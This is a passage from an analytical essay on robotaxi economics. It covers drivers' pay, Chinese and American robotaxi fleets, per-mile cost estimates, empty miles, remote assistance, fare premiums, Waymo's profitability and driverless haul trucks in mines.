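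Older figures from Gridwise look worse for drivers. Between July 2024 and July 2025, pay per trip rose by 3.5% nationally but only 0.4% in Los Angeles, and it fell in San Francisco, Phoenix and Austin. Trips per hour dropped sharply in San Francisco and Los Angeles but rose in Phoenix and Austin. These results don't contradict the later increase in San Francisco, which was in earnings per quarter and covered a different year. But they show that the choice of measure and date can greatly change the conclusion.

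In Atlanta, a drivers' union blames Waymo for lower pay, fewer fares and longer waits. *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the union has no hard data and relies on complaints and on screenshots of earnings that drivers post in a group chat. Drivers who are losing money are more likely to post.

None of this evidence shows how robotaxis affected drivers' pay. Gridwise says that its comparison cannot separate their effect from other changes in each market, and its summary doesn't give the number of drivers. The five cities also weren't a random sample, since Waymo chose them. A better study would follow the same drivers through a sudden change in the supply of robotaxis, such as the two months in 2026 when Waymo's cars stayed off freeways. If robotaxis had been taking work from human drivers, drivers who specialise in long trips should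 have become busier during those months.

Plentiful drivers can also make robotaxis less attractive through politics, because a fee on robotaxis would please more voters where more people drive for a living. The Atlanta union wants the city to keep robotaxis away from the airport and charge them 50 cents to $1 per ride to retrain drivers. A car that gives 20 rides a day would owe $3,650 to $7,300 a year.

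### High-wage and low-wage cities

Becker and colleagues compared the cost of transport in 17 cities in 14 countries, from Zurich and San Francisco to Delhi and Jakarta. They added up the costs of a taxi, such as the purchase price, insurance, fuel, parking and the driver's wage, then calculated how the total would change if the car were electric and had no driver. To separate the effect of prices and wages from that of local habits, they first assumed that taxis everywhere made the same kinds of trip as in Zurich, then repeated the calculation with each city's own speeds, trip lengths and passenger numbers.

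Rich countries gain most from automating taxis, because the driver accounts for more of a taxi's cost there. Suppose a car costs $40 a day everywhere, and the equipment and staff that replace a driver cost $30 a day. Where drivers cost $200 a day, automation cuts the total from $240 to $70, a fall of about 70%. Where they cost $35, the total falls only from $75 to $70. After automation, a ride costs about the same in both places, as Becker and colleagues expect in the long run.

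Their model assumes a mature, efficient service and the sensor prices they expected from mass production. It therefore addresses how much robotaxis would save once they work well, not whether those savings would repay the cost of inventing them. It also leaves out the extra passengers that lower fares would attract, which could matter a good deal in a poor city where many people can't afford a taxi.

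Boston Consulting Group (BCG) also expects robotaxis to stay concentrated in large, high-wage cities for at least a decade. It forecasts that they may not become viable until after 2040 in emerging economies with cheap drivers and weaker infrastructure. Weak infrastructure is a separate obstacle, so even if the forecast proves right, low wages may not be the only reason for the delay.

BCG forecasts about 850,000 robotaxis in China by 2035, compared with 350,000 in the United States and 120,000 in Europe. China was among the lower-income countries in the 17-city study, which used a median household income of $6,180 for Beijing and Chongqing and $43,585 for the American cities. If that forecast is right, low wages alone will not keep robotaxis away.

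### China's crowded driving trade

China has about 7.5 million licensed ride-hailing drivers, according to *一台没有方向盘的车，撞上了一群靠方向盘吃饭的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅). That figure counts licences, and many drivers are unlicensed or part-time. A university study puts the number of ride-hailing drivers at 37 million. Ride-hailing drivers gave around 31 million rides a day in April 2026.

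There are too few rides for the number of cars. The trade's rule of thumb is that a car needs 18 to 20 rides a day to break even. Cars in Shenzhen averaged 13 in April 2026, and nearly half of them got fewer than ten. By then, Shenzhen's government had warned newcomers about the market for 28 months in a row. Huxiu found figures for about eight cities, and none reached the break-even level.

In central Chongqing, the number of cars taking rides each day rose by 23% in the year to early 2026, even though rides per car fell by 10% and takings per car by 15%. Demand grew by about 10% on these figures, less than half as fast as the number of cars. People don't usually move into a job whose pay is falling unless their other options have become worse.

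A driver with nine years' experience in the eastern Chinese city of Lianyungang takes home a little over 200 yuan (about $30) for a 12-hour day. In another case, a passenger paid 92 yuan for a 38-kilometre trip, of which the driver received 67. The trip and the empty drive back cost the driver about 68 yuan, so he lost slightly more than one yuan on nearly two hours' work.

If cheap and plentiful drivers ruled out robotaxis, they would do so here.

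### The Chinese fleets

Three companies lead the robotaxi business in China. Apollo Go belongs to the search company Baidu, while Pony.ai (小马智行) and WeRide (文远知行) specialise in self-driving vehicles. Pony.ai's figures come from *截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's from *截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), their results for the third quarter of 2026. The vehicle costs and the ride figure for Shenzhen come from Huxiu.

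| | Apollo Go | Pony.ai | WeRide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 30 cities (October) | 2,768 robotaxis (September 30) | over 2,300 robotaxis (October 31) |
| Cost of a car | about 200,000 yuan ($30,000) | under 230,000 yuan ($34,000) | – |
| Rides per car per day | 23 in Shenzhen (may be Pony.ai's figure) | – | 21 in China |
| Claims to cover costs per car | – | in Guangzhou and Shenzhen | in Guangzhou |

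These fleets are large for robotaxis but tiny for China, which has more than three million registered ride-hailing cars. By August 2026 Apollo Go had given about 23 million rides in total, fewer than China's human drivers give in a day. Its cars covered about 34 million kilometres (21 million miles) in the third quarter, according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a report on Baidu's results. Waymo drove more than twice as far in the spring. Apollo Go is growing quickly in some places, and its driverless rides in Shenzhen rose by about 170% in three months.

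The Shenzhen robotaxis gave many more rides per car each day than a human driver's 13. Waymo's cars in California did about as well, with roughly 23 a day in September 2026. Part of the difference comes from longer hours, since a robotaxi can work through the night. The rides also seem to bring in less money. The Shenzhen robotaxis took in 338 yuan a day, or about 15 yuan a ride, in February 2026. Human-driven cars in neighbouring Guangzhou took in 363 yuan a day, or 27 yuan a ride, in late 2025. The cities and dates differ, but if the comparison is roughly right, the robotaxis gave 70% more rides and took in slightly less money. Their trips may have been short, or the company may have offered large discounts.

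Pony.ai and WeRide both say that their cars have positive "unit economics" in certain cities, meaning that a car brings in more than it costs to run there. This is a much weaker claim than saying the company makes a profit. Pony.ai's calculation leaves out head-office research, the cost of starting in new cities and expansion abroad, according to 虎嗅's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). After those costs, it had an operating loss of $68.7 million in the quarter on revenue of $44.6 million. WeRide gives no figure for profit per car. It spent 1.45 times its revenue on research, and its loss excluding share-based pay grew by 22% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026).

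The companies say that w now exceeds m in one or two cities, but they haven't shown that the savings repay the cost of development, as the condition N(w − m) > rF requires. BCG estimates that an operator needs 15,000 to 20,000 cars to cover its operating costs, several times as many as Pony.ai or WeRide has.

### Cheap cars

Cheap vehicles best explain how a robotaxi can compete with a driver who takes home $30 a day. In China, an ordinary electric car for ride-hailing costs 120,000 to 150,000 yuan, and a robotaxi costs 50,000 to 110,000 yuan more. Ride-hailing cars there must come off the road after six years. Spread over that time, the extra cost is roughly 25 to 50 yuan a day, no more than a quarter of the driver's earnings. The rest of those earnings can go towards remote assistance, cleaning and charging, which Chinese workers also do cheaply.

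A Chinese company would save money by keeping the driver if its robotaxis cost as much as American ones. Huxiu puts the cost of Waymo's newer car, the Ojai, at about $111,500 including tariffs, and at that price the extra cost would be about 280 yuan a day. BCG estimates that operating costs are 30% to 50% lower in China than in the United States because technology and service staff are cheaper. The 17-city study was right that low wages shrink the saving from removing a driver, but they also reduce the cost of the people who look after the robotaxi.

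Removing the driver also saves money on insurance. Pony.ai's premium per robotaxi has fallen to about 40% of the premium for a human-driven taxi, from about 50% in 2025. Insurance is a heavy cost for Chinese drivers, who typically pay 5,000 to 20,000 yuan a year. The saving depends on how safely the cars drive, so it would remain however low drivers' wages were.

Robotaxis could in principle cost less to run than a car whose driver earned nothing. Chinese drivers spend roughly 0.9 to 1 yuan a kilometre on their cars before paying themselves. Tesla's target for running its Cybercab at large scale is the equivalent of 0.84 yuan a kilometre, including charging and cleaning. This is not a measured cost, and Tesla has given no date for bringing the car to China. BCG projects a much higher cost for robotaxis in China, equivalent to about 40 American cents or 2.7 yuan a kilometre. That is more than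 the 2.4 yuan a kilometre that the passenger paid for the loss-making 38-kilometre trip.

### State support and exports

Chinese authorities have helped the companies by letting them onto the roads. BCG says approval is usually faster in China than in Europe or North America, and it expects China and the United States to lead partly because of supportive regulation. Pony.ai operates in central Guangzhou under a permit it received in April 2026. A draft traffic law from August would make companies responsible when their self-driving cars break the rules, and a national standard for these cars takes effect in July 2027.

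But the state also has to consider millions of struggling drivers. Since April 2026 it has capped platforms' share of a fare at 27%, which Huxiu interprets as an effort to steady drivers' incomes before letting robotaxis spread. Permits allow a company to run cars in Guangzhou, but the company still needs a reason to do so, whether profit or something else it expects to gain there.

Sales abroad are a more convincing reason. WeRide's robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan in the third quarter, and more than 90% of it came from outside China. Yet only about 600 of its cars were in the Middle East, its main foreign market. That leaves roughly 10 million yuan for China. If 1,000 cars were operating in China, each brought in about 110 yuan a day, or five yuan for each of its 21 daily rides. Either far fewer cars were carrying paying passengers or WeRide was earning very little from each trip.

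The foreign revenue may not all come from passengers. Local partners pay for WeRide's cars abroad and run the fleets. Pony.ai has a similar arrangement, and part of the growth in its robotaxi revenue comes from delivering cars to partners, according to *小马智行三季度Robotaxi收入占比首度逼近四成，经营杠杆效应逐步显现* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. A partner buys each car only once, and will buy more only if the first ones earn enough.

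Still, both companies are expanding into places where rides are expensive. Pony.ai and its partners plan to deploy more than 4,000 robotaxis abroad, over 2,000 of them in five European cities that include London, Manchester and Zagreb. Pony.ai says it is concentrating on markets with high fares. High fares don't always mean well-paid drivers. Gulf cities, for example, recruit many of their taxi drivers from poorer countries. But the company can earn more from each ride where fares are high, whatever a human driver would have been paid.

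Acemoglu and Restrepo found that countries short of workers tended to develop industrial robots first and then export them. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide have reversed this pattern. They developed their cars in China, which has many underpaid drivers, cheap vehicles and quick permits, and are now selling them where rides cost more. Guangzhou has been useful for building and testing robotaxis, but WeRide's accounts suggest that it is still hard to make money from them there.

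## Does removing the driver make a ride cheaper?

A robotaxi company has no driver to pay, but it takes on costs that an Uber driver normally covers, such as the car, charging and cleaning. Whether the ride gets cheaper depends on how those costs compare with the driver's pay, and on how much of its driving the car does with paying passengers.

### What a ride has to pay for

The driver accounts for over half the cost of an ordinary taxi service, according to *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), part of the International Energy Agency's yearly report on electric cars. BCG estimates that contracted drivers make up about 70% of ride-hailing companies' operating costs. But those drivers buy, fuel and insure their cars out of that money, and a robotaxi company has to pay for the same things itself.

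Carmakers once expected rides to become much cheaper without a driver. In 2019 General Motors estimated that ride-hailing cost about $3 a mile with a driver and would cost about $1 without one, according to Axios' *Parsing the profit formula for robotaxis*. Ride-hailing then made up only 1% of the miles people travelled, and the carmakers thought demand would soar once the price fell to $1 a mile.

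Waymo doesn't publish its cost per mile, but one can estimate it roughly from the size of its fleet. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company's 3,000 cars drove over four million miles a week in February, or about 190 miles a day each. The table combines that mileage with the IEA's estimate of what a newer Waymo car costs and Waymo's count of its remote staff. The other inputs, including all the wages, are assumptions.

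| Cost | Basis | Per mile driven |
|---|---|---|
| Car and sensors | $70,000, spread over five years | 20 cents |
| Electricity | 0.4 kilowatt-hours a mile at 25 cents each | 10 cents |
| Insurance and repairs | $15,000 a year | 22 cents |
| Cleaning and charging staff | one hour a day at $30 | 16 cents |
| Remote assistance | 70 people on duty at $30 an hour | 9 cents |
| Total before overhead | | 77 cents |

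The price of the car is uncertain. Huxiu put Waymo's newer model at $111,500 with tariffs. *Waymo vs. Tesla vs. Baidu*, investor research from Sacra, forecasts that the newer cars will cost less than $50,000 and puts the older Jaguars at about $150,000. But a car that drives 69,000 miles a year spreads its price over many miles, so even at $150,000 it would cost 43 cents a mile. Electricity for the computers and sensors adds even less. The IEA cites estimates of their power use from several hundred watts to over a kilowatt, and at 15 miles an hour a full kilowatt adds less than two cents a mile.

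Overhead is harder to estimate, and it could easily exceed everything in the table. It includes depots, maps, customer service, opening in new cities, and the engineers who keep improving the software.

### Why the cost studies disagree

In *The Cost of Self-Driving Cars Will Be the Biggest Barrier to Their Adoption*, Nunes and Hernandez (2019) estimated that using a robotaxi in San Francisco would cost nearly three times as much per mile as owning an older car. Ashley Nunes also argued that robotaxis cannot compete with the gig economy. The 2019 estimate assumed a robotaxi price of only $15,000, so expensive sensors don't explain the result. Robotaxis would have cost more even with free insurance, fuel and maintenance.

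Nunes and Hernandez mainly blamed low utilisation, since taxis carry passengers only about half the time. They also included the cost of people to oversee the cars' safety. They calculated that even with an unrealistically busy fleet and investors who accepted lower profits, robotaxis could compete only if this oversight cost less than the minimum wage.

Removing the driver could hardly make a ride cheaper if each remote worker could watch only one car. But Waymo had about 43 cars for each remote worker on duty in February 2026. At that ratio, a worker who costs $30 an hour adds about 70 cents to each car's hourly cost, far less than any American minimum wage. Waymo has largely solved the problem of paying for oversight, but its cars still have low utilisation.

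In *Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services*, Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston (2024) compared the costs of robotaxis and traditional taxis. They observed operating robotaxi services, interviewed 27 experts and counted frontline staff in more detail than earlier studies had. They found that robotaxis cost less to run than taxis, though labour was still a significant cost. How well robotaxis could compete depended most on utilisation and yearly mileage.

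In their model, adding cars per worker cut costs sharply when each worker had only a few, but the savings soon shrank. If a worker costs $30 an hour, going from two cars per worker to four saves $7.50 per car each hour, while going from 20 to 40 saves only 75 cents. Waymo already has so many cars per remote worker that adding more would save little money.

The highest estimate comes from the consulting firm McKinsey, whose *Getting on board with shared autonomous mobility* puts the 2024 cost at $8.20 for each mile a robotaxi drives in a typical American city with 1,000 of them operating. The car accounts for only $1.64 of this. Another $4.14 goes to local operations, which include mapping the city, testing the software there, and charging and managing the fleet. The remaining $2.40 covers central costs, such as launch teams and computing.

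McKinsey thinks the total could fall to about $1.30 by 2035. It expects car and central costs to drop by about 85% each, and local costs by about 70%. Those reductions alone would bring the total to about $1.85. Savings from larger local fleets, which McKinsey lists separately, may account for the other 55 cents. Either way, the forecast depends more on cheaper local operations than on cheaper cars.

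| Study | What it measures | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nunes and Hernandez | Robotaxi fare compared with owning an older car | $15,000 vehicle, safety oversight, investors' profit | Nearly three times as expensive per mile |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Cost of running a robotaxi compared with a traditional taxi | Detailed frontline staffing | Robotaxi cheaper |
| McKinsey | Cost per mile driven, in 2024 and 2035 | Mapping, testing, launches and central computing | $8.20, falling to about $1.30 |

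All three results could be right. A robotaxi can cost less than a taxi and still cost more than an old car that its owner drives. It can also be cheap to run each day while the company spends heavily on opening in new cities. Kaplan and colleagues estimated m, the yearly cost of a machine that does the job, while McKinsey's $8.20 also includes some of F, the development cost. McKinsey's figure will therefore be much higher for a company that is expanding fast than for one that has stopped expanding.

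None of the three compares robotaxis directly with the cheapest human competitor, an Uber driver who already owns a car. McKinsey's *The road to affordable autonomous mobility* makes that comparison and concludes that early robotaxis cost more than human-driven rides once overhead is included. McKinsey expects the difference to disappear quickly as robotaxis' cost per mile falls by more than half between 2025 and 2030.

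The IEA reported in 2026 that robotaxi rides still cost more than other ride-hailing in both the United States and China, though the gap had narrowed. The higher price in China is hard to reconcile with the low revenue per ride in Shenzhen, unless those rides were short or heavily discounted. The IEA is also unsure whether robotaxis will ever compete on cost with private cars, and it expects them to have little effect outside ride-hailing before 2035.

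### Paying for empty miles

If a robotaxi costs c for every mile it drives, and a share e of those miles are empty, then each mile with a rider costs

c / (1 − e)

In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. If each mile driven cost $1.00 in both quarters, this increase in empty miles would raise the cost per mile with a rider from about $1.70 to about $1.92, or 13%.

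Under the formula, an increase in the share of empty miles also adds more to the cost when that share is already high. Going from 10% empty to 20% adds 14 cents to the cost of a rider's mile, while going from 50% to 60% adds 50 cents. McKinsey's figures are per mile driven, so its 2035 figure of $1.30 would be about $2.50 per rider's mile if nearly half the miles were still empty.

This calculation probably overstates the cost of one quarter's extra empty miles, because the car and its insurance cost about the same whether the car is driving or parked. Suppose a car costs $100 a day plus 30 cents a mile, and carries riders for 100 miles a day. If 41.1% of its miles are empty, each rider's mile costs $1.51. At 47.9%, it costs $1.58, only 4% more. Having too many cars for the number of riders would raise the cost per mile more, because each extra car adds $100 a day.

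That may be what happened in California. Hubbard reports that miles with no ride assigned rose by 50% in the quarter, so the cars weren't simply driving further to reach passengers. Average rides also got longer, from 3.93 miles to 4.25, which should have reduced the empty share. Hubbard suggests three possible causes, but the data don't show which of them apply. Waymo may have added cars faster than riders, it may have sent cars to prepare new areas, or its cars may have been badly spread out while it gradually returned to freeways.

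Empty miles from preparing new areas or recovering from the freeway halt should fall again. Earlier data suggest they can, since the share of miles with a passenger rose from 45% to around 58% as the service matured, before dropping to 52%. But if Waymo has been adding cars faster than riders, its plan for 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 could raise the share of empty miles further.

Human drivers also drive empty, but Uber doesn't pay for their fuel or time between rides, whereas Waymo pays for its idle cars. Sacra puts Waymo's utilisation at about 35% and Uber's at 55%. These are probably shares of time, since more than half of Waymo's miles have a rider. Sacra also says demand for rides is about four times higher at the daily peak than at the daily low. Plentiful drivers therefore save a ride-hailing company much of the cost of waiting, as well as money on wages.

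### Who does the driver's other work?

A taxi driver does much more than drive. Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston (2023), in *Shifting, Not Shrinking*, took 11 robotaxi rides and interviewed 13 experts to find out who does the driver's other work when there is no driver. Service technicians clean and charge the cars. Remote assistants answer passengers' questions and help the software, and field agents deal with crashes and talk to the police. The app collects the fare, as it already does for Uber.

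Some of this work is new. Technicians start the software and download each car's data, and mechanics maintain the sensors as well as the brakes. Other tasks may disappear later. One expert said companies were considering whether cars could drive themselves to a charger or through a car wash at night. Another doubted that technology could replace the help drivers give disabled passengers.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a robotaxi company resembles an old taxi company more than Uber, because it needs its own cars and staff. In George Washington University's *Rethinking the Road* (2024), Kaplan points out that people easily forget labour hidden behind the scenes. Kaplan and colleagues estimated in their 2024 study that moving from taxis to robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%, while the remaining jobs would tend to pay better. If the cut were 57% and the remaining jobs paid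 20% more, the company would still spend only about half as much on frontline wages as before.

Cleaning adds to the cost of a driverless ride. Reist (2026), in *Cleaning Up Poop*, interviewed a contractor from Waymo's San Francisco depots who had found human faeces in the cars. Reist is openly hostile to Waymo, and one worker's account doesn't show how often this happens. But Bösch, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Cost-based analysis of autonomous mobility services*, warned that cleaning could cancel out the cost advantage of shared driverless fleets. If a car gives 23 rides a day, each additional hour of daily cleaning would add about $1.30 to the cost of a ride in the rough budget above.

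Some of the driver's work falls to people the company doesn't pay. A passenger quoted in The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) fell asleep during a ride and woke to find Los Angeles firefighters opening the door to ask if he was OK. A human driver would have woken him. The fire crew's time is part of the cost of the ride, but the city pays for it.

### Remote assistance

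Waymo's remote staff helped its cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, or about four stops for every 100 rides. In many cases the car must have been empty. Hubbard calculates a rate of 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles. If empty cars need help as often as occupied ones, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of experiencing such a stop.

Remote work per mile was the same in the second quarter, so total remote work grew with the distance the cars drove, even though they gave fewer rides. There was no sign that the software needed less help, but two quarters are too few to show a trend.

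Waymo had about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at a time in February 2026. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, before accounting for holidays and sick leave. Waymo says the workers don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a question, a worker answers it, and the software can reject the answer.

At the Californian rate, four million miles a week would produce about 19,600 stops. With seventy people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, or 36 minutes per stop. Answering a car's request usually takes far less time, so they must be doing other work or waiting. Some deal with collisions and emergency crews, and cars may also send requests without stopping. Waymo also needs spare staff for disruptions such as the San Francisco power cut.

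About half of these workers are outside the United States, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on a Senate investigation into seven companies. Waymo, the only one of the seven to use overseas workers, has told the Senate that it has staff in the Philippines. Its overseas workers need a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey objects that they are less familiar with American traffic law and have a slower connection. A message takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way, compared with 150 for workers in the United States.

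The extra tenth of a second should matter little when a car is stopped and waiting for advice. Bad advice is a more serious worry. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their software will ignore dangerous suggestions, though Markey's office doesn't say whether that worker was abroad.

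Overseas staff probably save Waymo very little. If American workers cost $30 an hour and overseas workers $10, which are again assumptions, using only American workers would have added about 30 cents to the cost of a ride in February. Waymo could afford that if Congress required it, so the economics of robotaxis do not depend on cheap labour in the Philippines.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff step in. The stops in Waymo's Californian filings give a partial indication for Waymo, but there is no comparable figure for most of the others. The companies also use remote staff differently. Tesla told Markey that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour. According to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, Waymo says its American staff can move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at two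 miles an hour but have done so only in training.

### Why do some riders pay more for no driver?

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, studied nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay from late November 2025 to January 1, 2026. The table gives the average San Francisco fares from Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026).

| Service | Average fare | Compared with Uber |
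|---|---|---|
| Tesla | $8.17 | −53% |
| Lyft | $15.47 | −11% |
| Uber | $17.47 | – |
| Waymo | $19.69 | +13% |

Tesla's low fare is weak evidence of how much removing a driver saves, because the company was still paying for both the technology and an employee to monitor it in its San Francisco cars. Tesla was probably subsidising rides to attract customers, as Uber and Lyft once did, although its cars also have fewer sensors than Waymo's and may be cheaper to run. It had about 156 cars to Waymo's 1,000, and its riders waited longer.

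Even Tesla's price of $1.99 a kilometre, or about $3.20 a mile, was more than three times the $1 a mile that General Motors had hoped for and at which robotaxis were supposed to take over. Obi (2026) found that the average Tesla fare between March 1 and April 14 was 41% higher than in December, which would make it about $11.50, still the lowest of the four.

Waymo's premium has been shrinking. Sherwood News reported that in Obi's first survey, in 2025, a Waymo cost 31% more than an Uber and 41% more than a Lyft, or about $9.50 and $11 more at busy times. By the end of the year, Waymo had lowered its prices while Uber and Lyft had raised theirs. A Waymo then cost an average of $2.22 more than an Uber, and a modest tip for the Uber driver would have made up the difference. *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that Amazon's robotaxis could also cost more than an Uber.

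Obi's chief revenue officer attributed the premium to excitement about the technology and to a "real preference to sometimes be in the car without a driver." The excitement should fade after a few rides, but the wish for privacy may last. Kaplan and colleagues mention a study of one pilot service in which some women preferred a car without a driver because taxi or ride-hailing drivers had assaulted them. These passengers have a reason to pay more for a driverless car even where human drivers are cheap and plentiful.

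In June 2026 Waymo began inviting frequent riders to pay $29.99 a month for priority matching, free cancellations and a 10% credit on their rides (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). The credit alone covers the fee only for someone who spends about $300 a month, or roughly 15 rides at the average San Francisco fare. Waymo evidently thinks some customers ride that often, and few people keep doing so for the novelty.

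People might not otherwise have taken some of these rides. YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026) compared emailed receipts from the first half of 2025 with those from the first half of 2026. Uber riders who had started using Waymo cut their Uber trips by nearly the same proportion as those who had not, but their total ride-hailing trips rose by 11%. The sample contained 268 Waymo users, all of them early adopters and unusually heavy users. They may have been about to travel more anyway, so the result is suggestive at best.

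The premium weakens the argument from plentiful drivers, because a robotaxi that can charge more doesn't have to beat a human driver on cost. At 23 rides a day, an extra $2.22 a ride brings in almost $19,000 a year per car, which is comparable to the saving from removing a well-paid driver in the earlier hypothetical example. But Waymo can charge a premium partly because it has too few cars to meet rush-hour demand. With 20,000 cars, and with Tesla charging less, it may have to give up the premium.

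### Is Waymo making a profit?

Alphabet, Waymo's parent company, does not publish Waymo's profit or loss. Its accounts combine Waymo with several unrelated young businesses in a segment called Other Bets, which lost about $4.4 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $1.6 billion. The totals don't show how much of the loss was Waymo's, or separate the cost of running cars in San Francisco, which fares might cover, from the cost of developing software and opening in new cities.

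Fares give a rough idea of what Waymo can afford to spend per mile. At the average San Francisco fare of $19.69 in Obi's study, Waymo's 4.08 million Californian rides in the third quarter would have earned about $80 million, or $2.41 for each of the 33.3 million miles its cars drove. The same fare would have earned about $2.93 a mile in the second quarter, when the cars drove a smaller share of their miles empty. Both figures could be too low, because Waymo's average ride in California is longer than the rides in Obi's study. Tesla's average fare and price per kilometre imply that those rides were only about two and a half miles long.

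At $2.41 a mile, Waymo's fares would cover the 77 cents of direct costs in the rough budget and leave about $1.64 a mile for overhead, or $55 million for the quarter. Sacra also treats Waymo's revenue from rides as higher than their direct costs. But if Waymo's full costs were still near McKinsey's estimate of $8.20 a mile, it would lose about $5.79 a mile, more than twice its revenue. At McKinsey's 2035 figure of $1.30, it would make a profit of $1.11 a mile at today's fares, though competition would probably have lowered fares by then.

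Sacra thinks Waymo needs cheaper cars, fewer empty miles, and utilisation closer to Uber's 55% to become profitable overall. Waymo is getting cheaper cars, but its empty miles in California rose in the third quarter. Matching Uber's utilisation will also be hard, because Waymo owns its cars, while Uber's drivers go home when demand is low.

Even if Waymo made a profit on every ride, the total would be small compared with the profit its investors expect. If it gave 650,000 rides a week across the country at $19.69 each, it would collect about $670 million a year in fares, before costs. Investors valued the company at $126 billion in February 2026. If they want a 10% return, Waymo must eventually earn $12.6 billion a year. That is about 19 times its present fare revenue, so the valuation makes sense only if Waymo becomes many times larger or finds other uses for its technology.

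## Did driverless machines come first in mines, on farms and on railways?

Driverless trucks have worked commercially in mines since 2008, according to Komatsu (2026), the Japanese manufacturer that sold them. That was 12 years before Waymo opened its service to the public. Mining fits the critics' prediction that automation comes first where tasks are simple and workers are scarce. Farms and railways fit it less well. Many farmers struggle to find workers but still drive their own tractors, and most trains have a driver although nobody needs to steer them.

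### Pethe's four conditions

In June 2026, Pethe argued that where driverless machines spread now depends on the operating environment, liability for accidents, the cost per unit of work, and operating experience, rather than on the limits of AI.

Mines do well on all four conditions. Their roads are private, fenced and mapped to the centimetre. The mining company often runs the trucks itself, and workplace safety law already made it responsible for accidents on its site. The trucks run day and night in places where labour is expensive. Mining companies have also had more than a decade to learn how to maintain driverless trucks and deal with unusual problems. Farms are in between, because the land is private but the farmer, the manufacturer and the software company share liability. Each condition is hardest for robotaxis to meet.

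Liability seems the weakest of these explanations. Pethe illustrates the trouble on public roads with *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about driver assistance, where the person at the wheel can share the blame. Waymo runs its own cars with nobody at the wheel, so its position is closer to a mining company's. Operating experience is partly a result of early success rather than a cause of it. The mining company Rio Tinto began trials of driverless trucks in 2008, only a year before Google started on cars, but the trucks could do useful work much sooner than the cars.

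### Keeping trucks and people apart

Many of the early trucks worked in the Pilbara, an iron-ore region of Western Australia that is almost the size of Spain but has only about 60,000 people. Caterpillar, Komatsu's American rival, put its first fleets there in 2013, at Fortescue and BHP mines, according to World Coal's *Caterpillar surpasses 5 billion t of material autonomously hauled*. Caterpillar (2026) says its work at Fortescue began in 2012.

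A control room sends each truck to an excavator. The truck follows a digital map, stops under the bucket, takes its load to a crusher or a waste dump and comes back. People in other vehicles have a screen that shows where each truck is about to go, and a red button that stops the system. The trucks also have lasers and radar, so if a large rock falls off one truck, the next one detects it and stops. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* reports that Rio Tinto's controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres to the south.

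The Department of Mines and Petroleum's safety code, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), advises mines to control who enters driverless areas and to keep the trucks away from people and crewed vehicles. It suggests separate roads for light vehicles and recommends trucks that shut down safely if part of the system fails. A mine can change its roads to suit the trucks, as Pethe points out, while a robotaxi company has to use a city's existing streets.

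These trucks do not drive especially well. The BBC's reporter saw a couple of them stopped by rough roads. A mine loses only a few minutes of work when this happens.

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviews 53 official summaries of incidents involving driverless trucks in Western Australia from 2010 to 2021. In ten of them, a truck lost its grip on a wet road, sometimes because a water cart had just sprayed it. One truck slid, turned sideways and rolled over, and two others hit another driverless truck. None of these crashes put anyone at risk. A truck that handles wet slopes badly can still be worth using in a mine because the mine keeps people away from it, but a robotaxi with the same weakness would not be fit for a city.

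### Longer hours and lower costs

In 2017 each of Rio Tinto's driverless trucks in the Pilbara worked about 700 hours more than an ordinary truck, and the unit cost of loading and hauling was about 15% lower. Mining Weekly's *Rio's autonomous haul service to be fully integrated by 2018* gives 1,000 extra hours and a 15% lower cost for 2016. If an ordinary truck works 6,000 hours a year, 700 extra hours from each of 100 trucks match the work of nearly 12 more trucks. These are the company's own figures. It also chose which mines to automate, so newer trucks or better roads may explain part of the gain.

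Driverless trucks gain some of their additional hours by not needing shift changes. *Autonomous mining through cooperative driving and operations enabled by parallel intelligence* describes a long test with five trucks at the Yimin coal mine in northern China. Each truck could make 35 trips a day without a driver and 26 with one. Human crews lost two hours a day to shift changes, which would account for only about two of the nine extra trips. Most of the gain came from driving faster and waiting less. The driverless trucks also used over 12% less fuel per ton of coal or rock. The researchers built the system they tested, so an outside test might find smaller gains.

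Mines can save a lot on labour too. A truck that runs around the clock needs at least four drivers, each working 42 hours a week. Assuming each driver costs $150,000 a year, including flights and lodging, the mine saves up to $600,000 a year per truck.

Miller and Price (2016), in *Autonomous Haul System Savings*, suggest that the rapidly rising cost of operators may have started the move to driverless trucks. But the improvements the big iron-ore companies reported were far larger than the savings from a smaller workforce. Mines may therefore have tried driverless trucks because drivers were scarce, but they kept them in large part because the trucks worked longer hours and drove more steadily.

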